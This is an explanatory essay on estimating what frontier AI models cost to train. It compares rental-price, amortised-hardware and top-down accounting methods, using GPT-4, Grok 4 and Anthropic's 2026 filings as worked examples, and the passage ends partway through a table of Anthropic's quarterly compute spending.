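# Bottom-up and top-down estimates of what frontier AI models cost to train

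## What can "the cost of training a model" mean?

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Companies rarely publish what they paid, so outsiders estimate the cost, and their estimates for the same model can differ by more than a factor of ten.

Figures for the cost of GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, range from about $40 million to $800 million. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training cost about $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* gives about $63 million, roughly the cost of renting the chips for that time. That figure comes from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs,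 Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending and fundraising is about $500 million. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* also estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy.

Measurement error explains only a little of the gap between $40 million and $800 million. For models trained on GPUs, as GPT-4 was, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central value for the type of estimate that gives $40 million, and of half to double for the hardware's purchase price. For GPT-4, those ranges are $12 million to $160 million and $400 million to $1.6 billion, which don't overlap. Both figures can be right, because the $40 million is the part of the hardware's value that GPT-4 used up, while the $800 million is what somebody had to spend on hardware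 before training could start.

### From chips to a finished model

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. The parameters start out random. Training repeatedly feeds the model text, compares its predictions with the actual text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This long first stage is called pre-training. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and The Decoder reports about 13 trillion of them for GPT-4. Post-training then uses chosen examples and graded attempts at tasks to turn the text predictor into a usable assistant. The *final training run* means the run or runs, including both pre-training and post-training, that directly produced the released model, excluding earlier trials.

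The arithmetic happens on AI chips, either GPUs (mostly from Nvidia) or Google's TPUs. Several chips share a server, and fast networking joins the servers into a cluster so that thousands of chips can work on one model at once. With this extra equipment, a cluster costs about twice as much as its chips alone, according to the mark-ups that Cottier and colleagues apply.

Estimators measure a run's hardware use in *chip-hours*, where one chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. Ten thousand chips running for 90 days use 21.6 million chip-hours. The unit of computation is the *FLOP*, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. Chips in training never reach their advertised peak speed because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. *Utilisation* is the share of peak speed they reach. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority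 of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training on Nvidia's H800, which has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 30%, an H800 performs roughly a billion billion FLOP in an hour. An estimator who knows only a run's total FLOP can therefore estimate its chip-hours, and from those its cost in dollars.

Before the final training run, frontier developers run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data, test which ideas hold up, and train models that they never release, as Denain and Wu describe. *R&D compute* is all the computing that a developer pays for to create models. At the three companies Denain and Wu examined, final runs made up only about 10 to 23% of spending on R&D compute. *Development cost* covers only one model, but it includes the data and staff behind that model as well as the final run, the experiments and the failures.

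A released model also needs chips to answer its users, which is called *inference*. Inference doesn't change the model's parameters, and its cost grows with every request, whereas the cost of a training run stops growing when the run ends. In 2023 Patel and Wong judged that inference cost several times as much as training. Epoch AI, the research group behind much of the public data on AI costs, has figures for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which training cost more than inference in 2025, at $4.1 billion compared with about $2.7 billion, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. I don't think this really contradicts Patel and Wong.

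Patel and Wong seem to have meant the training of a single model, while Epoch AI takes the $4.1 billion to cover all of Anthropic's R&D compute, including experiments.

### What the accounts record

Suppose a developer wants those 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network. (These numbers are invented but plausible.) Buying the cluster costs $400 million. This is a *capital expense*, money spent on something that will still be useful next year. Renting the same chips at $2 per chip-hour costs about $43 million. This is an *operating expense*, and the developer doesn't own the chips after the 90 days.

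A buyer's accountant would spread the cluster's $400 million purchase price over its useful life, because it can train other models after the first. This is called *amortisation*. If the price is spread evenly over four years, the charge is $100 million a year, or about $25 million for the 90-day run. Cottier and colleagues also spread the price over time, but they use a falling curve instead of equal amounts, with hardware losing about 28% of its value in the first year as better chips come out.

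The invented run therefore costs $25 million, $43 million or $400 million, and each figure is correct under its own definition of cost. Rent exceeds the amortised cost partly because a cloud provider's hourly price already includes energy and networking, as Cottier, Rahman and colleagues note in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary of their paper. The provider also wants a profit. In their data, rental estimates are about twice as high as amortised ones on average.

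A chip purchase appears in the accounts of whoever owns the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the computing capacity a developer uses from the capacity it owns, because some developers mostly rent. Anthropic, for example, filed an S-1, the prospectus that US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public, in October 2026. Its capital spending in the first half of the year was $482 million, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026), but computing cost it $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Capital spending therefore leaves out nearly all of the hardware Anthropic uses. The company now plans to equip some data centres itself and in some cases to buy the chips, so its capital spending could jump even if it used no more chip-hours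 for training.

An *expense* also differs from *cash paid*. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show a loss of $80 billion, most of it from a change in the value of its convertible notes, which are debts that can turn into shares. Tully writes that its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash over the same six months. Pay in shares is another expense that involves no cash, and Epoch AI includes it in its company totals. When a company buys hardware, it pays the cash early and records the expense over several years.

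The largest numbers in the news are often *commitments*, which are promises to pay later. Forlini puts Anthropic's at $542 billion to $567 billion, and some of the deals last as long as 20 years. Tully, working from the same filing, gets $630 billion, 70% of it under contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel. The two reporters probably added up different lists of contracts. Actual spending is far smaller; Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, even $542 billion would take more than thirteen years to spend. Much of the money will go to inference or to models that nobody has designed yet, so dividing it among today's models would make little sense.

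### Bottom-up and top-down estimates

A *bottom-up estimate* builds a cost from quantities and prices, for example chip-hours times dollars per chip-hour. The estimator needs to know, or guess, which chips the developer used and for how long, and the total excludes any item the estimator leaves out. Cottier and colleagues, for instance, leave out the cost of acquiring training data and data-centre costs other than servers and networking.

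A *top-down estimate* starts with a company's money (its accounts, leaked budgets, funding or commitments) and attributes part of it to a model. A complete set of accounts includes everything the company paid for. Attribution is hard because the same figures also cover inference and other models, and funding may include money that the company has not spent.

Authors use "bottom-up" slightly differently. Cottier and colleagues reserve it for their method of amortising hardware costs and adding energy costs, which they contrast with estimates from cloud prices. The wider sense of the term covers both methods, because a cloud estimate also multiplies a quantity by a price, and the two methods are more like each other than like a figure drawn from company accounts.

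Bottom-up estimates can be large. The $800 million for GPT-4's hardware is the number of chips times the price per chip, so it is as much a bottom-up estimate as the $40 million. Knowing how someone calculated a figure is not enough to know what it includes.

### Sorting the figures

Two separate choices determine what a cost figure includes. The first is whether to count the full purchase price of the hardware or only the share of its life used for the model, through amortisation or rent. The second is whether to count only the final training run, everything that went into developing that one model, or all of the company's R&D.

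| Charge for hardware | Final training run | One model's development | All of a company's R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice of its life | GPT-4: about $40 million (amortised hardware and energy); about $63 million (rental) | GPT-4: about $90 million (amortised hardware, without staff) | OpenAI in 2024: about $5 billion (R&D compute, not specific to GPT-4) |
| Whole purchase | GPT-4: about $800 million (acquisition cost) | GPT-4: about $500 million (top-down) | Full price of every chip that the company uses for R&D |

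The $90 million is another estimate by Cottier and colleagues, and the $5 billion comes from Denain and Wu. For GPT-4, counting the whole hardware purchase instead of a share of it multiplies the $40 million by twenty, while adding the computing for experiments only roughly doubles it. The choice of which activities to count matters much more across a whole company, because OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of the $5 billion.

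The $500 million figure fits its cell least well. A model's development includes its final run, so under consistent assumptions this figure should be at least as large as the $800 million to its left. It is smaller because different people made the two estimates and used different hardware prices. It also rests partly on what OpenAI reportedly expected to pay for computing and data in a single year, which is closer to renting a cluster than to buying one.

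## How is one training run priced from its hardware?

The $40 million and $63 million estimates for GPT-4 both cover its final training run on Nvidia A100 chips. Both start from a count of chip-hours, but they use different costs per chip-hour.

### The rental-price method

Often the best available number is the run's total FLOP, and two steps turn it into a rental cost:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

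cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the work one chip actually does in an hour (3,600 seconds). Epoch AI uses this calculation to convert the FLOP figures in its database of AI models into dollars.

Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so at 34% utilisation it performs about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour. Dividing the training total by this hourly figure gives 55 million chip-hours, which cost $55 million at $1 per chip-hour.

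The FLOP figure is itself usually an estimate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, prefers to count operations where a developer has published enough about the model:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each parameter needs about two operations per token (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. GPT-4 uses only some of its parameters for any given token, and only those count in this calculation. With 13 trillion tokens, 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies about 280 billion active parameters. Patel and Wong put the model's total at more than a trillion. When a developer publishes neither the model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI estimates the computation from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models with known FLOP.

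An estimate for GPT-4 can also start from the cluster. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that reproduces details from Patel and Wong's analysis, reports that the model was trained on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. That is 54 to 60 million chip-hours, so the $63 million total implies a price of $1.05 to $1.17 per chip-hour.

The close agreement between the two routes is weaker support than it looks. At full speed, 25,000 A100s would perform 6.1 to 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 to 100 days. Patel and Wong's total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 32 to 35% of that, and they report utilisation of 32 to 36%. The utilisation figure was probably calculated from the other numbers, in which case the second route only repeats the first calculation in reverse.

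A later SemiAnalysis article gives the same FLOP and number of days but about 20,000 A100s instead of 25,000, which would mean 43 to 48 million chip-hours at 40 to 44% utilisation. OpenAI has not confirmed either chip count. Epoch AI classes its GPT-4 estimate as "speculative", its least certain category, because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

### The amortised-hardware method

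Cottier and colleagues start with the hardware's purchase price and estimate how much of that value the training run used up. Calculating GPT-4's hardware cost from their inputs takes four steps.

The paper calculates the purchase price per chip by starting with the price of an A100, which was $15,000 in 2020. Nvidia's eight-chip server cost 1.66 times as much as eight separate A100s, and the extra covers the processors, memory, internal connections and the seller's mark-up. (For chips without a known server price, the paper uses 1.64, the average for three Nvidia chips.) Networking between servers takes about 19% of the cost of a whole cluster, so the paper multiplies the server price by 1.23. The result is about $30,600 per chip, or about $770 million for 25,000 chips, which is close to the paper's $800 million acquisition cost.

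**Value when training starts.** Cottier and colleagues tie the hardware's loss of value to the long-run improvement in GPU performance per dollar, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which means that a chip's value falls by a factor of 10^0.14, or 1.38, every year:

start value = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

They assume that buyers receive a new GPU 90 days after it goes on sale, which for the A100 means August 2020. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so a run of 90 to 100 days began around May 2022, when the A100 had been available for 1.75 years. By then each chip's value had fallen from $30,600 to about $17,400.

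**Value lost during the run.** The third formula charges the run for its share of a year's depreciation:

hardware cost = start value × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so 55 million chip-hours are about 6,280 chip-years. Multiplying 0.14 by the natural logarithm of 10 converts orders of magnitude into a yearly rate of loss, which gives the 0.32. The hardware cost comes to about $35 million. The formula approximates a falling curve with a straight line. Cottier and colleagues use it because they can estimate chip-hours more often than they can find the length of a run, and for GPT-4 it overstates the loss by only about 4%.

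**Energy.** The last step multiplies the chip-hours by the power drawn per chip and the price of electricity. Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts, and the rest of the server raises that to roughly 730 watts per chip. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPU servers draw 75% of their rated power on average and that a Microsoft data centre uses another 10% for cooling and power distribution. On these assumptions, the run consumes 33 gigawatt-hours, which costs $2.6 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

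The total is about $38 million, which rounds to the published $40 million. That is 69 cents per chip-hour, compared with $1 or more to rent a chip for an hour.

The cost estimates depend surprisingly little on the depreciation rate, even though it sounds like the shakiest assumption here. When Cottier and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, their estimates fell by 15% on average, and when they raised it to 0.18, the estimates rose by 10%. The effect is limited because faster depreciation removes a larger share of the hardware's value during the run, but also leaves less value when the run begins. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year since 2023. At that rate, GPT-4's hardware cost would be $38 million instead of $35 million.

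Changing the depreciation method matters more. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), a forerunner of the study, assumed that developers replace their hardware after two years, and it spread the price evenly over that time. Spreading the full $30,600 per chip over two years gives GPT-4 a hardware cost of $96 million. Spreading it over six years, as some cloud companies do in their accounts, gives $32 million.

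In all these versions, the run's cost also covers only the hours it used the chips. Chips lose value while idle too, but no model's cost includes that loss.

### Why renting looks twice as expensive

Cottier and colleagues began with a database of 796 notable AI models and picked the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out, between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices for hardware, which let them price most of the models both ways and find the twofold average gap. GPT-4 had the highest amortised cost of any publicly announced model, ahead of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which cost $30 million.

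The rental estimates also appear in the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives these costs, calculated by Epoch AI from cloud prices and adjusted for inflation:

| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | $4 million |
| PaLM | Google | $12 million |
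| GPT-4 | OpenAI | $79 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | $192 million |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | $41 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | $170 million |
| Grok-2 | xAI | $107 million |

If GPT-4's training run took 54 to 60 million chip-hours, the $79 million figure implies a price of about $1.40 per chip-hour. So the $55 million, $63 million and $79 million figures reflect different hourly prices for roughly the same number of chip-hours.

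Large developers rarely pay advertised cloud prices because they own their hardware or negotiate privately. When Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers for quotes, some were well below the public price, so the researchers used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment by default, even for short runs. OpenAI, with Microsoft as both its investor and its cloud provider, may well have paid less than that.

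Part of the gap, though, comes from the costs of the building, staff and loan interest, which Cottier and colleagues leave out of their amortised method. A cloud company recovers these costs through its hourly price. An owner has to pay them too, so the true cost to an owner is probably higher than the amortised figure.

Google's chips widen the gap further. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the rental estimate is more than six times the amortised one. Google designs its own TPUs, and during the study period it rented them out but did not sell them. They therefore had no purchase price, so Cottier and colleagues made two guesses for each version. They estimated that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that a GPU of equal performance would have sold for about $12,100. The first figure leaves out Google's design costs, and the second includes a chip seller's profit. They took the geometric mean,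 about $5,200. Valuing the chips at the full $12,100 would raise Gemini's amortised cost to at most $70 million, still far below the rental estimate of $192 million. Most of the remaining gap must be the difference between what a TPU costs Google and what Google charges its customers.

Only two models in the study allow a check against costs that their developers reported, and both are small by frontier standards:

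| Model | Cost from developers' reports | Rental estimate | Amortised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | about $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8–0.9 million |
| OPT-175B | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |

The training cost of BLOOM, an openly developed language model, is partly inferred from the whole project's cost of about $3 million and the final run's 37% share of its energy use. For Meta's OPT, the training log gives a rate of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours. Estimates based on rental prices were too high for one model and too low for the other, while the amortised method's estimates were too low for both. Cottier and colleagues still recommend the amortised method for frontier models because it accounts for the lower prices that big developers pay. That is reasonable, but two cases are very limited evidence, and they suggest treating $40 million as a low estimate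 for GPT-4.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has indicated that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, according to Stanford HAI. That is more than any of the estimates above, possibly because his figure includes experiments and staff.

### Which inputs move the answer

The table below changes one input at a time in the $55 million example.

| Change | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
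| None (34% utilisation, $1 per chip-hour) | 55 million | $55 million |
| 20,000 chips for 90 days | 43 million | $43 million |
| 25,000 chips for 100 days | 60 million | $60 million |
| 50% utilisation | 37 million | $37 million |
| 15% utilisation | 125 million | $125 million |
| Number format with half the peak speed | 110 million | $110 million |
| $2 per chip-hour | 55 million | $110 million |

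Leaked reports put the chip count here between 20,000 and 25,000, so uncertainty about it changes the cost estimate only modestly. Most recent models have had no such leak. Cottier and colleagues think that, across their whole dataset, chip-hours could be wrong by a factor of three and GPU prices by a factor of two.

*Utilisation* is typically between 30 and 50% in large training runs, according to Epoch AI, but it can be lower. *GPT-4 Tokens* partly attributes GPT-4's low utilisation to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart training from a saved copy.

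Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its graded results, should lower utilisation further. The model generates its attempts one token at a time, and the chips' arithmetic units sit idle while the parameters are fetched from memory for each token. Patel and Wong calculated that eight Nvidia H100 chips generating text for a single user from a trillion-parameter model would use less than 5% of their peak speed. Utilisation is higher in training because the chips can work on many attempts at once. But if a tenth of GPT-4's FLOP had gone into reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation (both numbers are invented), the run would have needed 68 million chip-hours instead of 55 million. Applying a pre-training utilisation to all of a newer model's FLOP will therefore probably underestimate its cost.

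The *number format* is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits reduces precision but increases speed, and an H100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. At 34% utilisation, GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken 17 million chip-hours on H100s in 16-bit, or under 9 million in 8-bit. Developers often don't say which format they used, and a wrong guess can double or halve an estimate. The format doesn't affect the estimate if the estimator already knows the chip-hours.

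The *hourly price* varies widely even for one type of chip. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists H100s from $1.49 an hour at the marketplace Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure, with Amazon charging $5.97 for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* averages prices from across the market, giving $2.82 an hour for the H100 and $3.68 for the newer B200.

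Most rentals are under private contracts of six months or longer, which public price lists omit. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about the prices in these contracts. The price it reports for a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as demand for AI services exceeded the supply of chips. The largest AI developers mostly sign for four or five years, so in 2026 they may still be paying a rate they agreed much earlier. A training run should therefore be priced at the rate in the developer's contract, which outsiders seldom see.

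This shortage is also a problem for the amortised method. By the formula above, an H100 should have lost about 65% of its value by March 2026, but one-year rents had fallen by only about a quarter since early 2023, from around $3 an hour to $2.35. Resale value can fall faster than rent, because an older chip has fewer years of rent ahead of it. But an owner who trains a model on such chips gives up the $2.35 an hour somebody else would have paid, and the amortised cost doesn't reflect that.

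### Estimates for newer models

The most detailed recent estimate is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training used 246 million H100-hours, based on what xAI had disclosed about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much it scaled up. At $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, the cost is about $490 million. Epoch AI also got $490 million by a second method, spreading the purchase price of the chips over the time they take to lose their value and adding the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

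So the usual twofold gap between renting and owning has disappeared. Low rents are a likely reason. In the first half of 2025, one-year H100 contracts cost $1.80 to $2.10 an hour, and cloud companies were competing hard to keep their chips in use. The second estimate also calculates depreciation somewhat differently from the 2024 study. Both estimates start from the same 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement is not evidence that this figure is right.

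There is some reason to doubt these figures. Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Doing that in 246 million H100-hours would require 57% utilisation in 16-bit, which is above the typical range, but only 29% in 8-bit. xAI may therefore have used 8-bit numbers for much of the work. If not, one of the two estimates is wrong. Epoch AI warns that both rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

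*Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's records, lists the FLOP of other large runs. The next table shows their estimated costs under the rental formula, assuming every developer used H100s in 16-bit at 34% utilisation and paid $2 an hour per GPU.

| Model | Developer | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 414 million | $830 million |
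| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 329 million | $660 million |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 261 million | $520 million |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 52 million | $100 million |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | Meta | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 41 million | $83 million |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 33 million | $66 million |

These estimates are rough. The figure for Grok 4 is $830 million here instead of $490 million purely because of the assumed utilisation and number format, and the others could be off by as much. GPT-5 is estimated to be far cheaper than the older GPT-4.5, so a developer's newest model need not be its most expensive to train. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished base model, separately from the main FLOP figure, so the table may leave out some post-training.

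A remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offers a loose check on this kind of estimate. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI, which quotes the remark, infers from benchmark scores that training the model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With the same H100 assumptions, but at that quarter's one-year contract price of $2.20 to $2.50 an hour, the formula gives $65 million to $74 million. This is the right order of magnitude, though perhaps a little high.

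The highest cost in Epoch AI's main database is $388 million, according to Malik's *70 Years of AI*. This entry is probably Grok 4, and its cost would be about ten times the amortised cost of GPT-4. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds the same roughly tenfold difference in a version of the data that runs to July 2026. Epoch AI's database and its separate analysis therefore seem to differ by about $100 million on the same run.

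Estimates for the newest models are scarce because developers publish less than they used to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data sizes or training times for several of their largest models. Its chapter on research and development has no section on training costs, although the 2025 edition had one. In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4 came out, Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known.

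## How is investment in a model inferred from a company's money?

AI developers disclose less about their hardware than they used to, but details of their finances still become public through leaks and share sales. A top-down estimate takes a company's total spending, subtracts what wasn't spent on creating models, and divides the rest among the models.

### From a company's total to one model

The procedure fits in one line:

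model's cost = (total spending − inference − sales − unrelated costs) × model's share

All the amounts must cover the period in which the company developed the model. The calculation subtracts spending on inference, sales, marketing and anything else that didn't help to create a model. Some of these unrelated costs are large. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic recorded a $2.0 billion operating expense for matching donations to charity, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The remainder is R&D spending, which covers computing, data and research staff.

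The choice of period matters because spending grows fast. In You's analysis, Anthropic's compute spending rises about fourfold a year. At that rate, moving a twelve-month window six months later doubles the spending inside it. Companies report by quarter or year, but work on a model may run from the middle of one year to the middle of the next, and outsiders rarely know when it began or ended.

Dividing by model is harder still. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on R&D compute in a year and releases three models, whose final training runs cost $300 million, $100 million and $50 million. (These numbers are invented.) The other $3.55 billion went on experiments and abandoned runs that helped all three. The cost of the largest model then depends on who pays for the shared work:

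| Rule for the shared $3.55 billion | Cost of the largest model |
|---|---|
| Charge none of it to any model | $0.3 billion |
| Split it equally among the three | $1.5 billion |
| Split it in proportion to the final runs | $2.7 billion |

Accounting records can't show which rule is right. An experiment that improved three models would have cost the same if it had improved only one, so there is no natural way to divide its cost among them. The choice of rule can change the answer ninefold even when the accounts are correct.

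The method also works much better for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which do little besides make and sell AI models, than for companies like Google and Meta. Google and Meta train their models on chips that also run search, advertising and video, and their published accounts don't separate the cost of a model like Gemini from the rest.

### Which financial evidence is best?

Audited accounts are the most reliable source, because an outside accountant has checked them and they should include everything the company paid for. A US prospectus must include audited accounts for past years. Rijo notes that the more recent quarters in Anthropic's prospectus are unaudited, and the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the information "is not complete and may be changed". Anthropic later added a full third quarter, on November 2, and had filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form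 S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) by November 17.

Leaked budgets and internal accounts are sometimes more useful than audited accounts, because a company's managers may track training and inference separately even when the published accounts combine them. But a reader of a leak often can't tell what a category includes, or whether a number is actual or planned.

Projections shown to investors are weaker evidence, because the company is trying to raise money and projections can't be audited. They become more accurate as the period they cover nears its end. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for the year was $4.5 billion of revenue. The actual figure was $4.585 billion. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed investors revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and the amended prospectus gave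 $16.956 billion. Profit was less predictable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an early report of an 11% adjusted operating margin for that quarter, but the amended filing put it at 15%. Revenue is fairly easy to define, while an adjusted margin depends on which costs the company leaves out.

Funding raised is even weaker evidence of investment in a model. It limits what a company without other income can spend, but it doesn't show when the company will spend the money or on what.

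Suppliers' sales are the least useful evidence. A supplier such as Nvidia publishes audited accounts, so its sales figures are accurate, but they combine the purchases of thousands of customers. They can rule out a claim that the whole industry spent more on chips than Nvidia sold, but are almost no help in estimating investment in one model.

### The $500 million estimate for GPT-4

The best-known top-down figure for GPT-4, about $500 million, dates from 2023. The analyst had no audited accounts and used every weaker kind of evidence instead. The analyst defines a model's cost as the full price of the hardware needed to train it, plus up to a year of energy, salaries and other running costs. The full hardware price counts even if the developer rents, because the analyst regards the long contracts that AI developers sign as more like mortgages than rent.

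The main evidence is a leaked budget, in which OpenAI expected to spend $416.45 million on computing and data in 2022, $89.31 million on staff and $38.75 million on unspecified other items. Excluding the other items, staff make up 18% of the $506 million total. The analyst's breakdown of a frontier model's cost is very similar, with 80% for hardware, 18% for staff and 2% for power.

The budget covers both computing and data, but the analyst treats nearly all of it as computing. The only specific data expense the analyst found was about $200,000. The analyst thinks even hundreds of thousands of hours of low-paid data cleaning and labelling would probably have cost less than $1 million. OpenAI's known deals to license news articles came after GPT-4. Treating the budget this way seems reasonable for 2022, though it relies on the absence of reports of larger payments for data.

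Four other pieces of evidence support the estimate, none of them strongly.

While raising money, Anthropic reportedly told investors that training the next version of Claude would cost $1 billion and use about as much computation as training GPT-4 did. Renting chips for that much computation would have cost about $55 million at $1 per chip-hour. If the report is right, the $1 billion must have covered far more than the final training run.

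The $10 billion OpenAI raised in 2023 can't have paid for training GPT-4, which finished in August 2022. The analyst takes the increase from the $1 billion raised in 2019 as a sign of heavy spending, but the money is better evidence of what OpenAI expected its later models and growing number of users to cost.

Inflection AI, another developer, had raised about $1.5 billion and had probably spent much of it on a supercomputer able to train a frontier model. That gives a rough idea of what a new competitor had to pay for equipment, but not of what OpenAI paid.

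Nvidia's data-centre revenue had grown over three years from under $1 billion a quarter to more than $3.5 billion. The analyst found this "reasonably compatible" with a few developers building clusters that cost about $1 billion each, but it is also compatible with hundreds of companies buying much smaller ones. Each quarter, the extra $2.5 billion would have bought the GPUs for six or seven GPT-4-sized clusters, so the sales figures would have been much the same whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million or $1 billion.

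### Does the hardware check confirm it?

The analyst also priced GPT-4's hardware directly. At $15,000 each, 25,000 A100s cost $375 million. If chips make up 70% of a cluster's cost, the whole cluster costs $536 million.

The chips' 70% share of the cost is the least certain input. It comes from a price breakdown for a server of Nvidia's newer H100 chips and a rule of thumb that networking between servers makes up a fifth of the total cost. The analyst considered anything from 50% to 85% plausible, which gives a range of $440 million to $750 million. Cottier and colleagues used the same price per chip, but their mark-ups for servers and networking reduce the chips' share to about 49%, which raises the total to $770 million. The top-down estimate's hardware check and the $800 million acquisition cost therefore describe the same purchase, and they differ almost entirely in the amount added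 for equipment around the chips.

The $506 million budget mostly covers a year of computing of every kind, while the $536 million cluster price is what a buyer, probably Microsoft, paid once for equipment that would last several years. The two figures are close, but they don't estimate the same quantity.

It is fairer to compare the budget with a year's rent. Running 25,000 A100s for all of 2022 takes 219 million chip-hours. At $1 to $1.15 per chip-hour, that costs $219 million to $252 million, or about half to three-fifths of the $416 million. OpenAI would have had at least $160 million left for data and for computing outside the GPT-4 cluster. The rent would take more than two years to reach $536 million. The close match between the budget and the hardware check therefore depends a lot on the budget covering one financial year. If the leaked budget had covered only six months, or if OpenAI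 had also rented a second large cluster for other research, the budget would have been very different but the result of the hardware check would have been the same.

The top-down estimate has other problems. The analyst deducted nothing for inference because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 the following year. That is mostly fair, but OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, and it launched an image generator in 2022. The estimate also uses spending for the calendar year 2022, which includes four months after GPT-4 finished training and leaves out any experiments from 2021. Finally, assigning the entire budget to GPT-4 assumes that OpenAI made nothing else. If GPT-4's share was half, the estimate falls to about $250 million.

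One reader of the estimate doubted that the computing bill could exceed $400 million, because renting the chips for the final run cost about $60 million and OpenAI would have had to spend about six-sevenths of its computing money on something else. Later evidence makes that split much more plausible, since $60 million is 14% of $416 million, which is within Denain and Wu's range for the share of R&D compute that goes to final runs. Still, their finding covers all of a company's research, so it supports $500 million better as a figure for OpenAI's spending in 2022 than as a figure for GPT-4. The development cost of GPT-4 alone, with computing charged at rental prices, was probably lower, which is consistent with Sam Altman's remark that it exceeded $100 million.

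### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus offers a much better starting point than a leaked budget. It has a line for compute and infrastructure, which came to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, adds the third quarter from the amended version. Together with the ratios of revenue to compute that Tully and Parekh quote, these totals are enough to reconstruct every quarter since the start of 2025:

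| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.9 billion | 251% |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.4 billion | 177% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.0 billion | 148% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | about $3.0 billion | about 147% |
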